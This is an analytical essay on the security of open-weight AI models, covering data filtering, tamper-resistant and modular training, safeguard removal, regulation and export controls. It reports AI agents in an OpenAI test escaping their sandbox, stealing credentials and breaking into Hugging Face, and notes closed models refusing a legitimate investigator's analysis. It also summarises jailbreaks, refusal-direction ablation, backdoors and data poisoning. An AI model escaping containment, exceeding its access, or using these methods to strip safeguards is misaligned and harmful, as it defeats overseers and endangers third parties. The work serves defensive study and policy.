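O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining text in two stages. A program first searched for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then be used to select which of the remaining documents to keep. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. In the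 strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, including a lot of harmless science.

The researchers measured the effect with harmless questions about related biology. They found that a model could do well on the standard test without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then removed the questions that a model could guess from the answers alone and added a second format that hid the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general abilities did not measurably suffer.

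O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science over 10,000 training steps. The models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, so an ordinary user wouldn't bring it back by accident.

The computing needed to try to remove this protection costs little. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost a little over $200 at the per-chip price of a Covenant participant's server. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, and they think data is the likelier obstacle. The datasets and tests they relied on had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that collecting good fine-tuning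 data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Even $20,000 would be nearly a hundred times the cost of the computing. Data that is actually dangerous should be even harder to put together than this harmless substitute.

That would exclude nearly everyone who fine-tunes models as a hobby, but not a government or a well-funded group. Also, once one group has assembled the dataset and shared it, or shared a model trained on it, nobody else has to assemble it again. Scarce data therefore delays the first removal but does little to stop later ones. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck data is.

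### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily if given the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstracts but poorly without them. An agent that can search the web may find such texts itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find them too, which would limit how much the model adds. That is less reassuring if a model is much faster than a person at finding and combining scattered papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a model without knowledge of a field searches it as well as a model with that knowledge.

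Filtering also works better for specialized knowledge than for behaviour. To explain a laboratory technique, a model needs particular facts that come from a small share of its training text, but it needs no rare facts to write abusive messages or go along with a harmful request. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data and sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. A developer therefore can't expect filtering to do much to prevent fraud or harassment.

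Hacking is harder to classify because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the person wants to repair it or exploit it, and a model that writes good software has to learn a great deal about how software fails. Casper and colleagues treat separating offensive from defensive skills as an open problem. Thinking Machines raises the related possibility that a capable model could work out the filtered material by general reasoning, which would make filtering less effective as models improve.

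The evidence on filtering so far comes mostly from small models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model got half the questions right on the standard test, and none of their models could compete with the best of similar size. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a larger model, in which one attempt at filtering was ineffective. They think the details of the filter may explain the difference, but developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so outsiders can't check.

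Better filters may at least discard less of the useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by researchers including some at Anthropic and Stanford, studies filters that select individual tokens instead of whole documents. In principle, such a filter could drop one passage from a paper and keep the rest.

### Training a model to resist changes

If a developer has already trained a model on data that includes dangerous material, it can try to suppress that knowledge and make the suppression hard to reverse, which researchers call tamper-resistant training. One of the better-known methods, circuit breaking, trains the model so that text on a forbidden subject disrupts its internal calculations but other text does not. Other methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights to withstand them.

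Developers often report that these defences survive hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. This gap is a good reason to ignore a developer's own figure until someone else has tried to break the defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gives several hundred steps, but it cites earlier work rather than a new test. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

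Several hundred fine-tuning steps don't require much computing. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Scarce data doesn't stop an attacker here either, because the knowledge is still in the weights and the attacker only has to bring it out. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking soon stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, so a company adapting a model for its own business might remove the protection without noticing.

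Tamper-resistant training is still useful in combination with filtering. Filtering alone could not stop models from answering from text that somebody supplied, but models with circuit breaking resisted doing so. However, none of the models O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted an attack that combined supplied text with fine-tuning.

Developers have begun to use some of these methods in releases, including gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies their real-world effectiveness as a key gap in the evidence, because researchers still find it hard to measure how robust a safeguard is. An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the tester chose the wrong settings.

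### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. To offer vetted laboratories a version with advanced virology and everyone else a version without it, a developer would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from one run. The company AE Studio developed the method, GRAM, in collaboration with Anthropic. It is the modular training that Amodei called promising.

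GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum

core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, it uses both the core and the virology module to make its predictions. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time, so most of what the model learns about virology collects in the module. Afterwards the developer can delete the module. Four modules give 16 possible versions, since each can be on or off.

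Roland and colleagues score the result by asking how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same kind of text equally well. A score of 1 matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.6 matches that model 60% of the way through training. In a small trial on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on stories about aliens with the relevant module on. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines with that module off, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without such stories. Both of these scores are well above zero because most of a story about a deadline is ordinary English.

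They also trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, which needed five training runs to produce five versions. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering. Filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, because they had learned them from the unlabelled text, while GRAM models scored 0.60. Once a module has begun to specialize, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from similar text, labelled or not. This could matter a great deal in practice, since nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But Roland and colleagues don't yet know what happens when the labelling errors follow a pattern, as they would if a filter consistently missed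 papers in one language.

Before releasing weights, a developer could delete the modules that hold dangerous knowledge and keep the full version on its own servers. An outsider who wanted to restore the model's knowledge of virology would have to retrain it, so the obstacle should be scarce data, as with filtering. Roland and colleagues tested this with only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one eightieth of what the model had been trained on for each. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues expect that even filtered models would recover some of the missing ability with more data or computing, so their test measures resistance to a casual attacker rather than a determined one.

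They repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that removal worked better in larger models. Part of the apparent gain in resistance comes from the design, because they limited the attacker to half a million tokens at every size while the training data grew. The scores are also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models still did better than the smaller ones on the subjects they were supposed to lack.

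GRAM might not work in a real release. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not what they can do, and have not established whether the separation survives post-training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in its production models and isn't sure it ever will. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

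The deleted module would also become a valuable secret. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model had about 49 million parameters, which would fit in a file of roughly 100 megabytes. If somebody leaked the deleted module, anyone with the released model could presumably add it back without any training, so the scarcity of data would no longer be an obstacle.

### Closed models are also misused

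Supporters of open weights are right that people misuse closed models too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The calculation about 5,000 people also applies here, because one person can find a jailbreak and post it for everyone.

A jailbreak usually exposes a closed model for less time than the removal of safeguards exposes a released one. Suppose somebody posts a working jailbreak once a month and the developer takes three days to block it. The closed model is then exposed about a tenth of the time, and anyone who uses the jailbreak risks losing their account. Once somebody uploads a released model without its safeguards, it is exposed all the time, and the developer can't cut off its users. The closed model loses this advantage if its developer never notices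 the jailbreak, so its safety depends on monitoring.

Closed weights can also leave the developer's control, as Meta's did when LLaMA leaked in 2023. A theft ends all six developer-held safeguards. If the thieves publish the weights, the result is the same as a release, except that nobody has tested the model for release. If they keep the weights, fewer people can misuse the model, but they may be the ones with the most money and skill. Filtering would still work after a theft, which gives closed developers a reason to use it too. With modular training, a developer could keep the dangerous modules on a few well-guarded machines, so thieves who took the general model would not get them.

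Keeping weights closed can still be useful even though they might be stolen. If the chance of theft were 10% a year, again an invented figure, a model would have about a 5% chance of being stolen in its first six months. By then, going by the recent lag, an open-weight model may be nearly as capable. So in most cases, developer-held safeguards would matter until somebody else released a similar model, which would happen well before any theft.

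Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes an argument similar to Hall's. He doubts that restricting American developers would keep malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities once capable models are freely available. The argument also applies to lasting safeguards, because filtering dangerous biology out of one model reduces the total danger only while nobody has published an equally capable unfiltered model.

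## Whether open contributors help defenders more than attackers

A developer who publishes weights can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, but gets outside help in return. NVIDIA and the other signatories of the July open letter think this is a good exchange, because many teams can find and repair a model's faults, as they do with open-source software.

### Why it works for software

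Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption program OpenSSL, is a good example. One computer could check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat, along with the message's length. OpenSSL didn't verify the length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back other data from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords.

The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL sat in public code for two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it separately in 2014, so publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it carefully. But the fix took only a few lines that checked a message's length. Programmers could see why it worked, and server owners installed it because their own secrets were at risk.

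Outsiders can find a model's faults too, usually by running it and watching what it does. But fixing a fault normally takes more training, not a short edit that anyone can check, and the fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded.

Whether people replace their copies depends on whom the fault hurts. A hospital whose model misreads drug doses will want the correction, but somebody using a model to write malicious software has no reason to install a version that refuses more often. Most software flaws endanger the person running the program, while weak refusals mainly endanger other people. More testers can therefore make a model better for honest users without making it any harder to misuse.

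A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maintainers privately and waits for a repair before publishing. But when the finding is a way to remove an open-weight model's refusals, no repair would reach the people who want to use it.

### A malicious contributor to xz

Open projects also have to deal with malicious contributors. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed its one overworked maintainer to accept more help, and Tan eventually became a maintainer too. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on a server without logging in.

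Tan hid the malicious code in compressed test files, which people rarely read, and put the instruction that activated it in the packaged release but not in the public code repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the code in March because logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions within days, before they had reached most stable systems.

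The case supports both sides. Open contribution let the attacker in, and reviewers missed the backdoor. But Freund, who didn't work on xz, could trace a slow login to its cause because he had the code. He was also lucky, since a faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for years.

A similar backdoor in a model would be harder to trace. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Other researchers at Anthropic later detected it by measuring the models' internal activity, which outsiders can do only if they have the weights. But Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, and a real attacker's might look different.

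Attackers may find it easiest to get in through data, the part of open-weight development that attracts the most outside contributors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The integration problem is therefore especially severe for data, because a project that accepts text from thousands of people has to check for a few hundred bad documents among millions.

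### What outsiders have learned from open weights

Some safety research needs access to a model's internal calculations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues gave harmful and harmless requests to 13 open-weight chat models. For each model, they averaged the internal activity over each kind of request and subtracted one average from the other. When they erased the resulting pattern, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones too.

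Developers learned from this discovery how shallow refusal training was, but it also gave everyone else a way to remove refusals without fine-tuning, and hobbyists soon wrote tools to do it. Hobbyists could apply the discovery to models they had already downloaded, while developers needed a new training method to benefit from it.

Research on open-weight models can also help developers of closed models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of small open models to compute strings of apparent nonsense that got the models to comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, which revealed a flaw that OpenAI could fix for all its users.

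Some alignment research can be done without downloading a model's weights. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Later researchers reproduced this in small open-weight models, where they could look for the cause. A closed developer could allow more of this work by giving researchers deeper access, but it would still choose who received it. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies grant special access for research on defence, and that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

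Open weights help most clearly by allowing independent evaluation. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, a private security firm and a competitor have all tested Z.ai's recent models, and none needed Z.ai's permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on June 16 and called its performance on safeguards and security mixed (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Anyone who doubts a result like that can repeat the test. But CAISI published its findings three weeks after the weights came out, so they could warn users and defenders but came too late to affect the release.

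### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a defender relying on open weights. The attackers were closed models, which OpenAI (2026) identified as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. OpenAI was testing both on a hacking benchmark with their usual safeguards off.

In its later technical report, OpenAI describes how the AI agents got out of their test environment. It had no direct internet access, only a server from which the agents could fetch software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, reached the internet on July 8, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others through a message board the agents had improvised on the software server. Another uploaded a dataset that made Hugging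 Face's machines disclose secrets when they processed it. By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of those machines and copied four private code repositories.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate suspicious events from routine ones. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days. This also kept the records, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

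OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on July 19, three days after Hugging Face published its account on July 16, and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI staff had investigated earlier alerts about the same kind of test on June 27, when they decided not to stop it, and on July 5. A closed developer's ability to monitor its models helped little here because nobody understood the warnings. OpenAI points out that its customer safeguards would have flagged the activity.

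The intrusion shows that refusals can hurt a defender, but it is weaker evidence that only open weights could have helped. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, and earlier membership might have made GLM-5.2 unnecessary, although using that model also kept the records private. Hugging Face writes that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises companies to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

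GLM-5.2 was useful because it would work through thousands of real attack commands without refusing. An attacker would value the same thing.

### What GLM-5.3 gave attackers

The strongest evidence that attackers gain concerns GLM-5.2's successor. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, it hoped to give defenders a head start before other models could build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to take over a machine. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic on September 29 that such a model was now free to download. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives their main results:

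| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

These differences could be due to chance, so the tests don't show which model is better. GLM-5.2 had scored zero on the second test. In a separate trial, a researcher ran GLM-5.3 on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

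Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple prompting techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Users can also remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3 itself, which Vonk estimates would cost about $1,200.

The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote in August that Z.ai would delay releasing the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen safeguards, and would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. One person they interviewed thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights. But Z.ai could keep those functions from unverified users only if the published weights lacked them or the safeguards worked, and Anthropic's tests suggest that neither was true.

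Z.ai's case for GLM-5.3 is that it helps defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's count of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit, but they also report that vetted organizations using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders can therefore find vulnerabilities on a large scale without published weights. In both cases, someone still has to fix the vulnerabilities. Z.ai's total averages about nine per project, and each takes a maintainer's time.

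Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so results from other evaluators matter. The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 failed the other ten and is far from a dependable attacker. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

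*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint American and British evaluation in July of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, as a sign that the threat may be smaller than the alarm suggests. Kimi didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. CAISI still gave Kimi a score of 32%, presumably for reaching earlier stages of an attack. The result stopped being reassuring about two months later, when Anthropic published GLM-5.3's 50 complete exploits on what appears to be the same benchmark.

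### What attackers have done so far

In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, real attacks looked less impressive than these test results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a researcher as saying that many of the AI-written exploits and malware in use weren't very good, and that attackers wanted to use the models on a large scale but didn't yet have the skill. But Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon pointed out that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen access could now download GLM-5.2 and make their own tools for writing fraudulent emails.

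If open models disappeared, some of these criminals would presumably go back to buying stolen access to closed ones, though a closed developer could cut that off when it noticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud and biology. Nobody can compile a similar report on private copies of GLM-5.3. Counting known cases would therefore make closed models look worse, relative to open ones, than they are.

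### How fast defenders can act

Suppose that a closed laboratory gives vetted defenders a model with a dangerous new ability, and that attackers can't use this ability until an open-weight model with it appears six months later. That six-month gap is within the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, and close to the five months between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3. In this example, repairing software and installing the repairs takes two months, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes 24. The table shows how long attackers have the ability before each defence is ready.

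| Defenders' head start | Two-month defence | 24-month defence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 months | 18 months |
| 3 months | 0 months | 21 months |
| None | 2 months | 24 months |

If a defence takes two months, defenders finish four months before release, and a longer delay adds no protection. The same six-month head start removes only a quarter of the exposure when the defence takes 24 months. Delayed release can therefore make sense for hacking but fail for biology, where Amodei expects defence to take years.

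The contrast between hacking and biology has exceptions. Software companies can send a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost, but hospitals and factories often run old equipment that they can't easily update. If owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, under 2% are still vulnerable after six months, compared with 50% if repairing half takes six months. In biology, an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. If acquiring these took a year after the open release, the 18 months of exposure would fall to six. Some biological defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, also work without a vaccine.

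The example also assumes that the right defenders get early access. Vetted organizations can repair widely used software on everyone's behalf, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through flaws in Hugging Face's own system for processing datasets, which outsiders had little reason to examine. A company with flaws like these but no vetted access gets a capable model on the same day as its attackers, so if its defence takes two months, it is exposed for two months. Open weights are better for such a company than no access at all, but earlier vetted access would protect it better.

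### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful missing number is the share of successful attacks that depended on open weights, but it is hard to measure. Hugging Face studied the full record of its own intrusion and couldn't tell whether a closed or an open-weight model was behind it. It found out only because OpenAI came forward. Police could sometimes identify the model from computers they seize, and closed developers could publish how many attackers they catch using stolen accounts.

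A controlled trial could measure the benefit to each side more directly. Researchers could build identical company networks and assign teams of similar skill to attack or defend them. Some teams would use a closed model with ordinary safeguards, some would have vetted access to the same model, and others would use an open-weight model they could modify. The researchers would record how long attackers took to break in and how long defenders took to notice and repair the damage. If vetted access helped defenders as much as open weights did, the security case for publishing weights would be much weaker. The trial should include small companies' staff as well as experts, because a defender without the machines to run GLM-5.3 gains little from being able to download it.

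Outside researchers could also track the vulnerabilities that Z.ai and Anthropic's partners reported, and count how many had a patch before GLM-5.3's weights came out and how many machines had installed it by then. Companies that run trusted-access programmes could publish how many applicants they reject and how long the others wait. To test the many-eyes argument, hosting companies could report how quickly customers move to a corrected model after somebody finds a fault. They should count faults that harm the customer separately from weak refusals, since customers have much less reason to replace a model that refuses too little.

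## Who answers for a model with many makers

Several people may have modified or distributed the copy of a model that an attacker runs, most of them with no idea how it would be used. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model the size of Kimi K2 and publishes the weights under a permissive licence. An accountancy firm in Lisbon fine-tunes it to answer tax questions and, without noticing, weakens its refusals. A hobbyist in Texas merges the firm's version with another fine-tune of the same base model, one that is good at finding software flaws. Volunteers compress the result to run on cheaper machines. A hosting company offers the file for download and runs the model for paying customers. Somebody then uses a downloaded copy to break into a hospital's computers.

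| Party | What it knows | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Its training data and test results, but not later changes | What goes into the weights and whether to publish them |
| Accountancy firm | Its own examples, but not the laboratory's data | Its own version, including whether to test the refusals |
| Hobbyist | How two finished models behave | Whether to combine them and publish the result |
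| Volunteers | How much accuracy the smaller file loses | Whether to publish it |
| Hosting company | Who has an account, and what paying customers ask | Downloads from its site and use of its own machines |

The hobbyist is best placed to notice that the merged model is good at hacking, but can't stop anyone who has downloaded it from using it. The hosting company could delete the file, but may have no reason to single it out from thousands of others.

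### What the EU requires of each party

The EU's AI Act places duties on a model's provider, usually whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider doesn't have to be in Europe, so the Chinese laboratory counts as one.

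A provider normally has to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the model is open source, the provider needs only the copyright policy and the data summary. The Commission doesn't count a model as open source if its licence forbids commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Alibaba released the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max with limits on commercial use, so it probably doesn't qualify.

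Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model that took less computing if it is capable enough. The provider of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. Kimi K2's pretraining took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a model like it could keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it.

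Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to recall a model. A recall would stop downloads from the laboratory, but the accountancy firm, the hobbyist and the attacker would still have their copies.

### How far ordinary fine-tuning falls below the line

The accountancy firm becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. Since fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, the firm would have to train on about a third as many tokens as the laboratory did to reach that threshold. K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the firm would need about 5.2 trillion.

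| Modification | Tokens | Share of original compute | Times below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, used three times | 30 million | 0.0002% | 172,000 |
| A run as long as O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore filtered biology | 300 million | 0.002% | 17,000 |
| Extensive training in a neglected language | 100 billion | 0.6% | 52 |

The threshold for K2 is about 10²⁴ operations, twice what the whole Covenant-72B run took. A modifier who can't find or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk, and even the language training in the table would stay below it.

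The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach its threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative measure so that people who adapt small and large models face the same test. But the amount of computing used doesn't measure how dangerous a modification is. Vonk put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, enough to rent one chip for eight days at the price of a Covenant participant's server. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that stripping a dangerous model's safeguards changes its systemic risk significantly. It would then have to find the uploader, who may have given only a username.

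Merging and compression need little or no training, so the hobbyist and the volunteers fall far below the threshold, even if the merged model is much better at hacking than either of the models it combines. The criterion also compares each modification with the original separately. If five people in turn each added a tenth of the original computing, they would add half in total, but none of them would cross the threshold. The hosting company is not the model's provider either, because the guidelines give that role to whoever developed and uploaded it. Only the laboratory clearly has duties under this part of the Act, although the accountancy firm and the hosting company may have others if they sell a product that uses the model.

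A laboratory's duties can also pass to another company. If the laboratory clearly excludes the EU from a model's release, but a European company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, so a small firm could have to document training it didn't do.

### Why American state laws stop at large developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits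 from 2028.

The accountancy firm, the hobbyist and the volunteers have nothing like that revenue or computing power. Exempting them from duties of this kind makes sense, because a hobbyist who merges two files has no safety department to audit. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya, discussing Amodei's testing proposal in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), similarly considers an exemption for small developers the right structure, since a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small open-source team.

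These thresholds can also exclude the laboratory that trained the model. K2's pretraining took about 3% of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models also fell below it. Whether a company is a frontier developer depends on whether it has trained at least one model above the threshold, not on how good its models are.

### What became of the proposal to restrict Chinese models

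In July 2026, while Kimi K3 was drawing attention, the Trump administration discussed restrictions on Chinese models of any size. The trade site PPC Land, summarizing an Axios report, lists several earlier plans. The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which requires companies to get a licence before supplying a listed firm with American technology. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped each plan, but some of those officials had since left.

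Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions. According to Tom's Hardware, he said officials had found watermarks from American language models in Chinese ones. But Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, had already reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

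*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a survey of American policy, reports that there was still no ban and no listing by mid-October. Anthropic had meanwhile made its models harder to distil. The company says its new measures cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and David Sacks suggested that such defences might reduce the need for government intervention.

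Congress has focused on what the government buys. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models, and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the ban extends to contractors. In October two members of the House introduced a bill to keep Chinese models and software built on them out of all federal agencies. Zhou also describes a Senate proposal for the next defence act that names ten Chinese developers and covers models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. The proposal was not yet law when Zhou wrote.

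The Senate proposal would cover every later version of the model in the example. If the laboratory were on the list, nobody could sell the Pentagon the tax assistant, the merged model or the compressed copy. Officials would often struggle to apply the rule, because many uploaders don't name the model they started from. Distillation is harder still to judge. Inkling's training used some data from Kimi K2.5, and whether that makes it a Chinese derivative depends on how officials read "substantially".

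Purchasing rules can protect government systems from a faulty or backdoored model. They don't affect someone who uses a model to attack a hospital, because the attacker isn't seeking a government contract. A company that hopes to sell to the government, however, may avoid Chinese base models and everything outsiders have built on them, which hurts honest contributors.

### Chips and remote computing

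The strongest American measure since July concerns computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the other countries as Macau and those under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must also check who owns their customers. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

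Mishcon de Reya considers computing power the only realistic thing to control, because chips are scarce and traceable while anyone can copy software for almost nothing. This is a good argument about the next large base model, given how badly Moonshot needs chips. It doesn't hold for the others in the example. The accountancy firm needs only a few chips for a short time, the hobbyist and the volunteers need hardly any, and a rule about significant volumes of computing won't apply to somebody who rents one chip for eight days. The rule also can't affect weights that are already public.

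An article in Just Security argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, partly because fine-tuning communities and developer networks now span every continent. This overstates what these communities have achieved, since they have not made a base model that competes with the leading ones.

The rule also burdens contributors who have nothing to do with Chinese laboratories. To prevent smuggling, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. Contributors in these countries, such as AI Singapore and Thailand's SCB 10X, could still rent from an American-owned data centre, but a project that wants its own new chips may have to wait for a licence.

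### The decision to release

The laboratory can do more than anyone else in the example, because its decision affects everyone who comes later. If it had left dangerous material out of the training data, or withheld the weights until defenders were ready, the hobbyist would have had less to work with. But it controls only its own model, and a rival may publish a similar one the same month.

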